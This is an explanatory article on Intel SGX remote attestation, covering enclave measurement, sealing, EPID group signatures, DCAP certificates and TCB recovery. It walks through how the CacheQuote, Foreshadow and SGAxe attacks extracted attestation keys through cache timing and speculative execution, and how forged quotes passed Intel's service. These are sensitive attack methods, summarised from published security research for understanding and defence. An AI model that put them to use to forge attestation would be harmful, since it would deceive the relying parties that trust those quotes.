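# Intel SGX: compromised attestation keys, removal from consumer processors, and what carries over to AI verification

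## How an SGX enclave proves itself to a distant party

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a set of processor instructions that lets a program run inside an enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas) describes the aim as protecting a computation on a computer whose privileged software may all be malicious. A company that rents a server might use SGX so that it need not trust the cloud provider with its data, and a film distributor might use it to protect decryption keys sent to customers' PCs. Intel engineers published the design in 2013. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Intel first shipped SGX in processors for personal computers and later extended it to servers.

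Shielding a program does little for a distant party, who cannot see whether they are connected to an enclave or to an ordinary program imitating one. SGX therefore also provides remote attestation, a signed statement of which code is running on which kind of hardware that the distant party can check.

The idea of proving to a distant party what software is running came from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), an older security chip that PC makers had already adopted widely. While a computer starts up, the TPM collects hashes of each layer of software that loads. On request, it signs those values together with a nonce, a fresh random number from the questioner that prevents the reuse of an old answer. The questioner then compares the values with a known-good state, as *Peacock* (2026) describes. Someone who wants to check one application must therefore also judge everything beneath it, from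 firmware to operating system. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013), Intel's founding paper on SGX attestation, explains that SGX measures a single program, so the questioner has to trust only that program and the processor, including the processor's firmware. Intel also ran the checking service itself because, according to its *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018), its designers had noticed a lack of services for using the TPM in general-purpose attestation.

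### Enclaves, measurement and sealing

An enclave lives inside the address space of an ordinary program. The operating system still loads it, schedules it and moves its pages in and out of memory, and can refuse to run it at all, but it cannot look inside. A read from outside returns a dummy value and the processor ignores a write, as Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*, explain in the background to their attack. The protected zone ends at the edge of the processor package. Inside the package, code and data sit in the clear. In the original design a dedicated engine encrypts whatever leaves for the memory chips and detects both tampering and the replay of old contents. (Later server processors gave up part of that protection, and the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks of 2025 exploited the difference.)

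Since untrusted software builds the enclave, the processor logs the contents, position, and security flags of each page. When the enclave is complete, the processor stores the final SHA-256 hash of this log in a register named MRENCLAVE. This hash, called the enclave's measurement, changes if even one byte is different or the same pages are loaded in a different order.

A second register, MRSIGNER, identifies the enclave's builder. The builder supplies a signed certificate containing the expected measurement. The processor checks the signature, compares the expected measurement with the one it has just computed, and then stores a hash of the builder's public key. All enclaves from one builder share this value. A remote party can therefore require one exact build, which means revising the requirement with every update, or accept anything a given vendor has signed, which means trusting the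 vendor's judgement about future versions too. Both registers describe the enclave at launch and do not record what the program does afterwards.

An enclave loses its memory when it exits, so any secrets it needs later must be stored on a disk that the operating system controls. Sealing protects them by encrypting them under a key that only that enclave can derive. The EGETKEY instruction computes this key from a secret inside the chip and the enclave's identity. The processor supplies the identity itself, so an impostor that executes the same instruction gets a different key. The same enclave on another machine also gets a different key, because the chip's secret is different. The enclave's author can tie the key to MRENCLAVE, so that only the identical build can open the data, or to MRSIGNER, so that later versions from the same author can open it too. A security version number prevents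 old, possibly flawed software from opening what its repaired successor has sealed. An owner who sells or lends a machine can change one stored value, which changes every sealing key on the platform.

These derivations use two separate secrets in the chip. *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient* (Swami, 2017) describes them as the Root Provisioning Key, of which Intel keeps a copy, and the Root Seal Key, of which Intel says it keeps none. Outsiders cannot tell whether the chip generates the Root Seal Key internally or receives it from a machine in the factory, and Swami advises assuming that Intel could know it.

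### One attestation, from challenge to secret

A service provider may want to give a decryption key to its own enclave on a machine it does not control. Anati and colleagues set out the exchange in 2013, and *OPERA* (Chen, Zhang and Lai, 2019) describes how Intel ran it in practice.

1. The provider sends a challenge that contains a nonce.
2. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys and hashes the public one together with its answer to the challenge. It then executes EREPORT, naming the enclave that is to read the result. The processor writes a report with the measurement, the signer, the mode the enclave runs in, the security version of the platform and the hash that the enclave supplied. It adds a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key.
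3. The untrusted application carries the report to the quoting enclave, an enclave written by Intel that runs on the same machine. The quoting enclave derives its own report key and recomputes the checksum. A match shows that a real enclave on this very processor produced the report.
4. The quoting enclave replaces the checksum with a signature made with the attestation key, the private key that signs such statements. The result is the quote.
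5. The quote travels back over the network to the provider. The provider has the signature checked, compares the measurement with the one it expects, and confirms that the hash matches the public key and the nonce.
6. The provider encrypts its secret to the enclave's fresh public key. The enclave decrypts it and can seal it for later use, so that many applications need to go through all this only once.

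The report must go through a second enclave because its checksum uses a symmetric key, and anyone who can check such a checksum can also forge one. That does no harm inside a single processor, where only the EREPORT instruction and the receiving enclave ever have the key, but the key can't be shared with a distant party. That party needs an asymmetric signature, which SGX produces in software in the quoting enclave. The attestation key used for signing has no more hardware protection than any other enclave's data, and in 2018 the Foreshadow attack read it using only software.

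*PRA-TLS* (2026) separates two roles in step 5. The verifier checks the signature and appraises the contents, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine. In the first version of SGX, these were different organisations because the quoting enclave encrypted every quote so that only Intel could read it. The provider forwarded the quote to the Intel Attestation Service, which returned a signed verdict covering only the platform. Intel told providers in the service's specification that they were responsible for checking the enclave's identity, so a provider that looked only for an "OK" would have accepted any enclave, including an attacker's.

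### EPID, a signature that hides the signer

The simplest way to make quotes checkable would be to give each processor its own key pair and a certificate from Intel. Brickell and Li (2009), both at Intel, rejected this for consumer devices in *Enhanced Privacy ID* because a certificate identifies the machine, so anyone who checks it could track that machine across transactions. Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) is instead a group signature scheme, in which one public key checks signatures from a great many private keys without revealing which of them signed. According to Chen and colleagues, Intel grouped processors by type and patch level, and each group held millions of machines.

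The mathematics has two parts, a membership credential and a revocation tag. The credential comes from a joining protocol that Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation*, give in full. Intel holds a secret number $\gamma$ and publishes $w = g_2^{\gamma}$ along with some fixed group elements $g_1, g_2, h_1, h_2$. The processor picks a secret $f$, which Intel must never see. It sends $C = h_1^{f} h_2^{y'}$, in which a random $y'$ masks $f$, and proves that it knows both exponents. Intel picks random numbers $x$ and $y''$ and returns them together with

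$$A = (g_1 \cdot C \cdot h_2^{y''})^{1/(x+\gamma)}.$$

The processor sets $y = y' + y''$ and keeps $(A, x, y, f)$ as its private key. These numbers satisfy

$$e(A,\; w\,g_2^{x}) = e(g_1 h_1^{f} h_2^{y},\; g_2),$$

where $e$ is a bilinear map, a function with the property that $e(u^a, v^b) = e(u,v)^{ab}$. The left side contains the exponent $\gamma + x$, which cancels the $1/(x+\gamma)$ inside $A$. Under a standard hardness assumption nobody without $\gamma$ can invent new numbers that fit the equation, so a private key that fits it works as a membership card.

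Showing the card would identify the processor, so it instead signs with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that the processor has a card and reveals nothing else. The processor also chooses a base $B$, publishes $K = B^{f}$, and proves that the exponent in $K$ is the $f$ in its card. It includes the message in a hash inside the proof, which makes the proof a signature on that message.

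Whether an observer can link two signatures to the same processor depends on $B$. If the processor picks a new random base each time, an observer who holds $(B_1, B_1^{f})$ and $(B_2, B_2^{f})$ would have to decide whether the two hidden exponents are equal. This is the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible in the groups that EPID uses, so the signatures are unlinkable. If $B$ is fixed, for instance as a hash of the verifier's name, the same processor produces the same $K$ every time, and $K$ serves as a pseudonym. A verifier with a different name sees an unrelated pseudonym. Some verifiers need pseudonyms to detect repeat requests, such as a server that issues only one content key per device.

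Intel offered both modes, but with less privacy than the mathematics allows. Its service required each provider to put its identifier in the first 16 bytes of the name from which the base is derived. Swami concludes from this that SGX signatures were never unlinkable. That seems too strong, because the base still changes every time if the remaining bytes are random. Swami also has a better-founded complaint, which Chen and colleagues share. Only Intel could open a quote, so Intel learned which provider was attesting which enclave, and the provider had to trust Intel's result.

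### Revoking a key that nobody has seen

A thief who obtains $(A, x, y, f)$ can sign quotes for enclaves that do not exist. EPID uses revocation lists to exclude that key without identifying honest machines.

The private-key list contains stolen secrets. For each entry $f'$, the verifier computes $B^{f'}$ and rejects the signature if the result equals $K$. The test takes one exponentiation per entry and works even with random bases. But nobody can calculate $f$ from $B$ and $K$, since that is the discrete logarithm problem on which the scheme rests, so the list can include only keys that thieves publish or investigators recover. Once $f$ is public, anyone can also run the test on old signatures and identify the ones made by the machine that held it. Brickell and Li meant this as a penalty for the revoked platform.

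Intel uses the signature list to revoke a key it has never seen. In Brickell and Li's example, a media server gives a content key to a device after attestation, and the content key later turns up inside piracy software. The server looks up the attestation through which it issued that key and passes on the pair $(B_i, K_i)$ from the signature. From then on every signer has to prove, without revealing $f$, that $K_i \neq B_i^{f}$ for each pair on the list, which the thief cannot do. Honest machines have to compute this proof too, and each entry takes about three exponentiations for the processor and two for the verifier. Swami points out that the list can grow long if a thief signs many times with random bases before anyone notices. Nobody can tell that the resulting pairs came from one key, so Intel has to list every suspect signature.

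Intel's specification also defines a group revocation list, for revoking a whole group. Intel can use it without knowing which key leaked, but the group's honest members are revoked too.

Revocation does not cover a careful thief who uses a stolen key only now and then, for attestations that nobody has reason to suspect. Brickell and Li admit that Intel could probably never revoke a key the thief does not use, and answer that an unused key does no damage. That is fair, but a key in quiet use does damage and leaves no evidence for either of the first two revocation lists. Brickell and Li expected revocation to be rare because, with well-built secure storage, a thief would need to attack the device physically, but Foreshadow needed no physical access. Van Bulck and colleagues add that anonymity makes a leak worse, because a single key can vouch for any number of fake machines and the remote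 party cannot tell these from genuine ones.

### DCAP, a certificate for every server

Data centres had little use for anonymity and disliked depending on Intel's service. Intel lists their objections in its guide to the replacement, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). Some networks cannot reach the internet at run time, and some organisations will not outsource trust decisions. Peer-to-peer systems do badly with a single point of verification, and EPID's privacy properties conflict with other requirements in some environments. Under DCAP, each server signs with its own certified key, and the relying party can check the quote itself.

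The check follows a chain of ordinary signatures, described in Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation of a product built on enclaves. Only Intel holds the root key, which signs the certificate of an intermediate authority. That authority signs a certificate for the provisioning certification key (PCK) of a particular platform. The PCK certifies the server's attestation key, which signs the quote.

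The Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) connects Intel's certificates to a physical processor. A small Intel enclave on the server uses the EGETKEY instruction to derive it from the Root Provisioning Key. An enclave that Intel has not signed has a different MRSIGNER, so EGETKEY gives it a different key. Intel has its own copy of the root key, so it can compute the same PCK and certify the public half. The quoting enclave generates the attestation key and obtains a report signed with the PCK, which contains the new public key and the quoting enclave's own measurement. In servers with several processors, the processors must first establish common root keys. Intel's registration service for these servers either stores the keys or discards them after deriving the PCK, depending on how the operator registers.

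A relying party downloads the certificates occasionally and caches them, so it can verify quotes without contacting Intel each time. This scheme gives up the anonymity that EPID was built to provide, because each quote now leads to a certificate for one platform. Per-platform certificates also make revocation simpler, because Intel can revoke one without knowing the platform's private key, although it still has to learn that the key was stolen.

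| | EPID | DCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | One member key in a group of millions | One attestation key per server, under that server's PCK |
| Who checks the quote | Intel's online service | The relying party, with cached certificates |
| What the signature reveals | The group | The individual platform |
| How Intel revokes a stolen key | By the secret $f$, by a suspect signature, or by the whole group | By the platform's certificate |

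Which scheme a machine uses depends on its processor. Intel stated in 2022 that all its consumer chips with SGX, and the small-server Xeon E line, supported EPID, while its Xeon Scalable data-centre processors supported only DCAP from the Ice Lake generation onward. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) lists EPID attestation as deprecated, and Intel closed the service behind it in 2025. Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine rather than one program, also uses the DCAP chain. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that an SGX enclave signs TDX quotes and that TDX relies on the PCK and Intel's certification service.

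### TCB recovery and the status of a machine

A genuine processor may still have a known vulnerability, so a quote has to show how up to date the machine's patches are. SGX's protection depends on a set of parts called the trusted computing base (TCB), which consists of the processor's logic and firmware and Intel's own enclaves. Intel restores trust after a flaw through a process called TCB recovery, in which it updates these parts and marks machines without the update as out of date. Intel's technical notes state that the company can update some components through software and others through firmware, but cannot change the processor's logic. The most Intel can do about a flaw in the logic is issue firmware that works around it.

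The recovery depends on keys that change with the version. Each updatable component carries a security version number, which goes up when Intel fixes a security bug (Anati, *TEE* slides, 2016). A firmware fix gives the processor new sealing and provisioning keys through a one-way function. Patched firmware can still compute the older sealing keys and so read old data, but unpatched firmware cannot compute the newer ones. Under EPID, the machine then had to contact Intel and register a new signing key. Under DCAP, Intel issues a separate PCK certificate for each patch level. It also publishes a signed file, the TCB info, that summarises which updates exist and which versions are insecure. Verifiers compare their providers' machines against this file (Fortanix, *Act Now Recent Security Changes to Intel Remote Attestation*).

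The comparison gives a status rather than a yes or no:

| Status | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has the required updates and a safe configuration | |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The updates are in place, but a setting leaves a weakness open | Hyper-threading, which lets two threads share one core, is switched on |
| SWHardeningNeeded | The enclave's own code must contain a countermeasure | A flaw that firmware alone does not close |
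| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the above | |
| OutOfDate | The platform lacks a required update | The operator has not installed new firmware |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The platform lacks an update and also has an unsafe setting | |

A fully patched machine can thus fail to reach UpToDate, and the relying party has to decide how to respond. SWHardeningNeeded is especially awkward because, according to Intel's notes, its certification service provides no information for assessing whether a given enclave contains the countermeasure. The relying party has to find that out from the source code or from whoever built the enclave.

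Timing is also a policy choice. If the status changed on the day Intel published a fix, a service could lock out a large share of its users at once, so Intel describes grace periods during which a relying party keeps accepting unpatched machines. A longer grace period keeps customers connected but gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw that prompted the update.

### What a valid quote asserts

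A valid quote shows only that someone holding an attestation key that Intel has certified for a platform at a stated patch level signed a report containing a particular measurement, enclave signer and hash of user data. To conclude that its program is running safely on that machine, the relying party must make several further assumptions.

Attestation depends first on trusting Intel. According to Sharemind, Intel must guard its signing keys and its copy of each processor's Root Provisioning Key, and release only enclaves that do not misuse the keys they can derive. Under EPID, the relying party also had to trust Intel's verdict on every quote.

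Attestation also does not show that the program is secure. Swami imagines an enclave that launches a missile once two different generals have approved. The code adds one to a counter and only afterwards marks that general as having voted. A hostile operating system can interrupt it between the two steps and submit the same approval again, so that one general counts as two. The measurement is correct and the quote is valid throughout. In Swami's other example, a cloud host answers the attestation with a real enclave and then handles the rest of the conversation outside it. The fresh public key in step 2 above prevents this only if the designer ties all later messages to that key. The enclave's author must also deal with side channels, such as the traces that a program leaves in the processor's caches, because SGX does not.

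A signature proves that the signer has the attestation key, but not that the key is still inside the processor for which Intel certified it. A quote also does not show where the machine is or who can open its case. Brickell and Li wrote in 2009, before SGX existed, that if an attacker can easily extract a device's private key, the verifier cannot tell the attacker's proof from the real device's until the issuer revokes the key.

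## Foreshadow, 2018: the attestation key read by software

In 2018 two groups of researchers extracted secrets from Intel's quoting enclave. CacheQuote recovered one of the four numbers in a machine's EPID private key, which was enough to recognise that machine's signatures. Foreshadow recovered the whole key, which made it possible to forge quotes.

### CacheQuote: part of the key, through timing

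The number that leaked was $f$, from the private key $(A, x, y, f)$. Every quote contains a value

$$s = r + cf \bmod p,$$

where $c$ is a hash that appears in the signature, $p$ is a public 256-bit prime, and $r$ is a random number that the quoting enclave picks afresh each time and then forgets. While $r$ stays secret, $s$ reveals nothing about $f$. But someone who learns a few bits of $r$ for each of many signatures can work out $f$.

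*CacheQuote* (Dall, De Micheli and colleagues, 2018) reported such a leak in the routine that raises a number to the power $r$. The routine processes $r$ in five-bit blocks. Its programmers disguised which stored value it uses for each block, but they let it skip leading zeros, so a short $r$ takes fewer rounds. A full-length $r$ takes 51 rounds. A run of 49 means the top seven bits are zero, which happens about once in 128 signatures.

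The researchers counted rounds by watching the cache, the small, fast memory in each processor core that holds recently used data. They controlled the operating system, as SGX assumes an attacker may, and interrupted the enclave every few instructions. At each interruption they timed accesses to their own data to see which parts of the cache the enclave had just overwritten. After 10,600 signatures, their software had identified 37 clean runs of 49 rounds, a little under half the number expected. Each run gave seven known bits, for a total of 259, slightly more than the 256 bits of $f$. A standard lattice-reduction algorithm then found $f$. The researchers estimated that fewer than 7,500 signatures would be enough if they inspected the unclear traces manually.

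This broke the unlinkability that EPID was built to provide, because anyone who knows $f$ can identify the machine's signatures, including old ones, by testing whether $K = B^f$. Dall and colleagues give the example of Signal, a messaging service that used enclaves to match users' contact lists and did not want the attestation provider to know which servers were doing it.

Knowing $f$ is not enough to forge a signature, because a valid signature also proves knowledge of $A$, $x$ and $y$, and the timing leak revealed none of them.

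Only Intel, or someone with Intel's decryption key, could also have used the attack in practice. The quoting enclave encrypts every quote to Intel, so an outsider who measures the rounds still can't read $s$ or $c$. To test their method, the researchers had to modify a copy of the quoting enclave so that it encrypted to their own key. A real attacker would also have needed control of the target machine to take the measurements. The practical danger is therefore small, but the result is more worrying as evidence about the code, because Intel's programmers had plainly tried to remove timing leaks from one of the most sensitive routines in SGX and had missed one.

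### How Foreshadow read enclave memory

Foreshadow exploits speculative execution, in which a processor runs later instructions before earlier ones have finished and before it has established whether the program was allowed to run them. If a permission check fails, the processor discards the results, but it does not return the cache to its earlier state. An attacker can therefore write instructions that read a forbidden byte and use its value to choose which of 256 slots in the attacker's own memory to load. The processor discards the byte, but the chosen slot is now in the cache and loads faster than the other 255. The attacker times all 256 and learns the byte. Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, used this technique to let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory.

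Enclaves seemed immune to Meltdown because a read from outside returns the dummy value instead of failing, so the attack's discarded instructions had no secret to work with. Van Bulck and colleagues later showed a conference audience a February 2018 press report that enclaves remained "protected and completely secure".

The processor substitutes the dummy value only after it has translated a program's virtual address into a physical one and found that the physical address belongs to an enclave. It translates the address using page tables, which the operating system maintains. In a virtual machine, a second translation follows before the enclave check. The attacker marks the page table entry for the enclave's page as absent. Translation then stops at once with what Intel calls a terminal fault, and the processor never makes the enclave check.

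The entry marked absent still contains a physical address. According to Intel's *L1 Terminal Fault* (2018), the processor speculatively uses that address to search the first-level (L1) data cache, the one nearest to the core. It passes any data it finds there to instructions that it will soon discard. Intel publishes little about how its processors work internally, but Weisse, Van Bulck and colleagues suspect in *Foreshadow-NG* (2018) that Intel ran the cache search in parallel with the translation for speed.

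Data in the cache are unencrypted, but they leak only from the L1 cache, so the attacker has to get the secret into it first. One way is to interrupt the enclave just after it has used the secret. Another is to run the attack at the same time on the core's other hyper-thread, which shares the L1 cache. The most powerful way uses the SGX feature that lets the operating system move encrypted enclave pages out to normal memory and back. Van Bulck and colleagues noticed that the instruction that brings a page back decrypts it and leaves all 4 kilobytes in the L1 cache, so an attacker who controls the operating system could read an enclave's entire memory even when the enclave was not running.

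Foreshadow exploited a fault in the processor, so even an enclave with flawless code could leak data. *SgxPectre Attacks* (2018) also took attestation keys from the quoting enclave, but by exploiting particular patterns in the code inside an enclave. Most of the toolkits that developers used to build enclaves, including Intel's own, contained those patterns. Developers could in principle remove them, but an enclave's author had no comparable defense against Foreshadow. The basic version of Foreshadow also did not need administrator rights, so enclaves were at risk from other customers on the same cloud machine as well as from the machine's owner.

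### From one key to forged quotes

Foreshadow breaks the secrecy of enclave memory but can't change what an enclave computes. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (*Foreshadow*, USENIX Security 2018) also used it to break the integrity of attestation, because a quote is trustworthy only if the key that signs it stays secret.

Foreshadow first targeted the quoting enclave's sealing key. The quoting enclave stores the attestation key on disk, encrypted with this sealing key, which it derives again whenever it needs to sign. Intel's code erases the sealing key from memory as soon as possible. But the attacker controls the operating system, which can pause an enclave at almost any instruction, so the attacker can pause it before the key is erased and read the key.

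The researchers used the sealing key to decrypt the file on disk, outside the enclave, and obtained the attestation key. Anyone with that key can forge a quote without using an enclave. They write in the measurement the relying party expects and sign the result, skipping the processor's report and the quoting enclave's check of it. The encryption that kept Dall and colleagues from reading real quotes does not prevent forgery, because anyone can encrypt to Intel's public key. The researchers sent their forged quotes to the Intel Attestation Service, which approved them.

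The Foreshadow researchers also extracted a second secret, from Intel's launch enclave, which controls which enclaves may run on a machine. They used it to start enclaves that Intel had not authorised.

Most uses of SGX begin with attestation, so a forged quote undermines everything that follows. Van Bulck and colleagues describe a user who sends the private key of a cryptocurrency account to what looks like a wallet program in a remote enclave. The host has forged the quote and put its own public key in it, so it can decrypt what the user sends. The host can also read and alter traffic between the user and a real enclave, or return made-up results for a computation it never ran. An attacker with an enclave's sealing key can decrypt its stored files, change them and seal them again, and the enclave cannot detect the change.

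Observers disagreed about whether SGX's architecture was at fault. The discoverers called Foreshadow an implementation bug that left the architecture intact, in a passage quoted by Anjuna, a company that sells software for enclaves. An opinion piece in Dark Reading, *Foreshadow, SGX & the Failure of Trusted Execution*, blamed the architecture because enclaves share a processor with the attacker's programs, and doubted that anything short of full isolation could be secure. The leak was a bug, and Intel removed it from later chips. But the leak led to forged quotes because the design kept the machine's attestation key in an ordinary enclave, where any flaw that exposed enclave memory would expose the key too. In their slides, the discoverers similarly advised designers of trusted execution environments to avoid a single point of failure.

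### Why one leaked key endangered every machine

Van Bulck and colleagues wrote that the extracted keys affected millions of devices, although they had attacked only their own machines. They argued that because an EPID quote hides which member of the group signed it, a relying party that learns of one stolen key cannot reject only that machine's quotes. Until Intel revokes the key, any quote from the group might be forged.

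A hypothetical case shows how much of this depends on anonymity. A company pays volunteers, per machine, to run calculations in enclaves on their home computers. It sends each calculation to several machines and accepts the answer most of them return. A thief extracts the key from one PC and writes an ordinary program that imitates a thousand enclaves, each with its own forged quote.

Under unlinkable EPID, the program picks a new random base for each quote, so nothing in a thousand quotes reveals their common origin. The company forwards them and gets back a thousand approvals. If the group has two million members, a thousand new volunteers are only one in two thousand, which is unlikely to raise suspicion. The thief collects a thousand fees and, with enough fake machines assigned to the same calculation, can outvote the honest ones.

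Suppose the company later catches fake number 17 returning a false result. It passes that fake's quote to Intel, which puts it on the signature revocation list, and the thief can't sign anything further. The other 999 fakes stay connected until the company asks everyone to attest again, and the company doesn't know which ones they are. It could find them in its records only if someone recovered $f$ itself.

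With per-processor keys, as in Intel's later scheme, DCAP, each quote comes with a certificate for one platform. A thief with one stolen key can still produce a thousand quotes, but they all lead to the same certificate, and the company can see this when the second one arrives. That does not prove fraud, since one real machine can run several enclaves. But a company that pays per machine will pay only once, and it can refuse to give two copies of a calculation to the same platform, so the thief would have to break into a thousand machines to pass for a thousand. When the theft is discovered, Intel revokes one certificate, and only that machine's owner loses service.

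EPID also had a middle course, a linkable mode in which all thousand quotes would show the company the same pseudonym. The discoverers stress on their website, *Foreshadow*, that nobody can trace an attestation report to the identity of its signer. That remains true in linkable mode, since a pseudonym does not name a machine, but the company only needs to see that the thousand quotes share one signer. *New exploits plunder crypto keys and more from Intel's ultrasecure SGX* (2020) reports that, after another theft of attestation keys, an Intel spokeswoman recommended linkable mode as a way to detect misuse. The mode does less against a thief who spreads the forgeries out, because a thousand companies that each receive one forged quote see a thousand unrelated pseudonyms. With per-processor keys they would all see the same certificate, but they would notice only if they compared certificates.

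Neither remedy helps when a single forged quote is enough. If the company had sent all its volunteers the same decryption key, the first fake enclave would have obtained it, and the other 999 would have been unnecessary. The discoverers' argument is therefore strongest for services that count machines or rely on their independence. If a service gives every enclave the same secret, one stolen attestation key exposes that secret under any signature scheme, and anonymity mainly makes the thief harder to find and block.

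### Disclosure and repair

Two teams found the flaw separately. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium notified Intel on 3 January 2018. A group from the Technion in Israel, the University of Michigan, the University of Adelaide and CSIRO's Data61 in Australia reported it on 23 January. Intel and both teams made Foreshadow public on 14 August. By then Intel had shipped new microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside a processor, under an earlier security advisory.

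Intel's *Q3 2018 Speculative Execution Side Channel Update* (2018) lists the affected chips as sixth- to eighth-generation Core processors and two families of small-server Xeons. It rates the SGX flaw's severity 7.3 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity. The low integrity rating is hard to reconcile with the fact that Intel's own service had accepted forged quotes.

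Software alone could not fix SGX, because the operating system would have to apply the fix, and SGX assumes the operating system is the attacker. The new microcode empties the L1 cache whenever the processor leaves an enclave and after the paging instructions that had let attackers load pages into the cache at will. While an enclave is running, its data must still be in the cache, and with hyper-threading an attacker on the same core can read it.

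Intel left relying parties to deal with this remaining gap. With the update, quotes show whether hyper-threading is on, and Intel suggested that a verifier might reject machines with it on if the risk is unacceptable. The processor also derives different keys in each setting, so data that an enclave seals with hyper-threading off cannot be opened with it on. Weisse and colleagues doubted that rejecting machines would work for consumer devices. A service would have to ask ordinary users to change a firmware setting, which would slow down everything else on their PC. Intel had once advertised hyper-threading as adding up to 30% to performance. The researchers had run Foreshadow from a neighbouring thread before the update but had not yet managed to repeat it afterwards, so they could not confirm whether the gap was usable in practice.

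Keys that attackers might already have taken needed a separate remedy. Nobody could tell which machines were affected, so Intel replaced all the keys through TCB recovery. Each patched machine received new sealing and attestation keys. A stolen key stayed tied to the old version, so a relying party could reject it by refusing out-of-date platforms. The CERT Coordination Center's *Intel processors are vulnerable to a speculative execution side-channel attack* (2018), a public warning from a US body that coordinates responses to security flaws, also advised operators to consider changing the keys of their SGX applications in case someone had already copied them.

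This remedy spared Intel from having to identify any thief, but it also shut out every honest owner who had not installed the update. Those owners were not always at fault, since the microcode usually arrived through firmware from the PC's manufacturer. Any grace period for them also kept stolen keys usable. New processors later removed the flaw itself. Shepherd, in *Three new Spectre-style flaws revealed that affect Intel chips*, reported that Intel planned to start with its Cascade Lake server line.

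### The same flaw outside SGX

While investigating the reports, Intel found that the fault also exposed data outside enclaves. Everything that runs on a core shares its L1 cache, and a terminal fault skips the other late checks as well as the enclave check. Intel named the whole class L1 Terminal Fault, and the researchers named the two new variants Foreshadow-NG.

One variant threatens the operating system. When the system moves a page of memory to disk, it marks the page table entry as absent and may leave old data in the rest of the entry. A program that touches the missing page can then read whatever the L1 cache holds at the physical address those leftover bits form. The program can't choose the address, which limits the attack. Operating systems now fill such entries with addresses where no memory exists.

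The variant for virtual machines is more serious, because a guest controls its own page tables. It can write any address into an entry and mark that entry absent. The resulting fault skips the second translation, which confines a guest to its own memory, and the processor treats the guest's number as a real physical address. A cloud customer could therefore read data belonging to another customer, or to the provider's own control software, if that data had passed through the same core. Providers have to empty the L1 cache each time they enter a guest and, with hyper-threading on, keep customers who do not trust each other off the same core. Patches against Meltdown did not help, because they remove secrets from the attacker's address space, and this attack needs no valid address for the secret.

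### Whether anyone used it

No public evidence emerged in 2018 that anyone had used Foreshadow outside a laboratory. Intel described the attack as highly sophisticated and said it knew of no reported real-world exploits in *Resources and Response to Side Channel L1 Terminal Fault*, published with the August disclosure.

This is weak reassurance about the theft of attestation keys. The attack leaves no trace in typical log files, according to the discoverers, and an attacker with administrator rights could probably erase any sign that remained. The thief may also own the machine, in which case there is no victim present to notice. The relying party would see nothing wrong with the forged quotes. Intel's word "sophisticated" describes finding the attack better than repeating it. The discoverers added basic support for this type of attack to SGX-Step, an open-source research tool. Such attacks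 are hard to devise but easy to deploy widely once written, as the piece in Dark Reading observed.

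## SGAxe, 2020: keys taken again, and how repairs were enforced

Intel's repairs for Foreshadow stopped attackers from reading the first-level (L1) data cache directly. In 2019 several groups found that Intel processors also leaked data from smaller internal buffers, which hold data in transit between the core, the cache and the rest of memory. Intel named these flaws Microarchitectural Data Sampling. An attacker could sample data passing through a buffer but could not choose which data to see. Intel responded with microcode that overwrites the buffers whenever the processor switches between programs that should not see each other's data, and with new chips hardened against the attack.

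Van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues (2020) found in *CacheOut* that neither measure was enough. The L1 cache evicts old data to make room for new data, and some of the evicted data pass through the line fill buffer, one of the leaky buffers, along a path that Intel had not documented. The overwriting therefore cleans the buffer too early, while the victim's data are still in the cache, and the attacker then forces those data out into the buffer. A load instruction that is bound to fail picks them up there, and the attacker recovers them through cache timing, as in Foreshadow.

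The attacker can also choose what to evict. An item's address determines which of the cache's 64 sets it goes into, so an attacker who fills one set with their own data pushes out the victim's data there. Earlier researchers had found that about 0.1 bytes per second still leaked after Intel's repair, which looked negligible. CacheOut leaked up to 2.85 kilobytes per second and could reconstruct whole pages of memory in order.

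### The sealing key again

The researchers reused Foreshadow's method of loading an enclave's data into the cache, which moves an enclave page out to normal memory and back. Intel had blocked this method on older chips by emptying the cache afterwards. The researchers' laptop had a Whiskey Lake processor with a Foreshadow fix built into the silicon, and they infer that the chip did not empty the cache when an enclave finished.

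The failing load relied on TSX, a feature that groups memory operations into transactions that succeed or fail as a whole. Intel's microcode also blocked TSX on any core where an enclave was running, but some of the enclave's data stayed in the cache after it stopped, and the researchers could then use TSX again to read it. As a test, they put a small picture of the Mona Lisa in an enclave and recovered 71% of its data in five runs.

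The researchers again targeted the quoting enclave's sealing key. They paused the enclave just after it had loaded the key and never let it resume, then swapped the page of memory holding the key in and out for about a minute and a half while sampling it. Noise left 747,000 possible keys, which they tested in five seconds using a checksum in the encrypted file that only the right key satisfies. Careful programming could not have prevented this, since the enclave was not executing anything at the time.

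This first demonstration used a copy of the quoting enclave that the researchers had compiled and signed themselves. It held test keys. Whiskey Lake laptops had a separate flaw in their integrated graphics, and because owners could not disable the graphics, Intel would not mark these machines as trusted or give them real attestation keys. For SGAxe, the follow-up, the team used a desktop with an older Coffee Lake Refresh processor and an external graphics card, which let them configure the machine as Intel required. According to a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2020), they recovered the sealing keys from "Intel's production quoting enclave" and used them to decrypt the machine's attestation keys.

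The desktop had every available update, and Intel's service gave it a trusted status. The researchers had told Intel about CacheOut in October 2019. Intel published an advisory in January 2020 and scheduled the microcode that fixed the cause for 9 June. For about eight months, a trusted status meant that the owner had installed every repair Intel had released, while Intel knew of a flaw that none of them fixed. A relying party could not have learned this from a quote.

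### What the stolen keys signed

The researchers built their own quoting enclave, which signed anything they gave it, and Intel's attestation service accepted the results. On their website, CacheOut, they then invited the public to message a Twitter bot, which replied with a quote containing the message. The sender did not need a machine with SGX.

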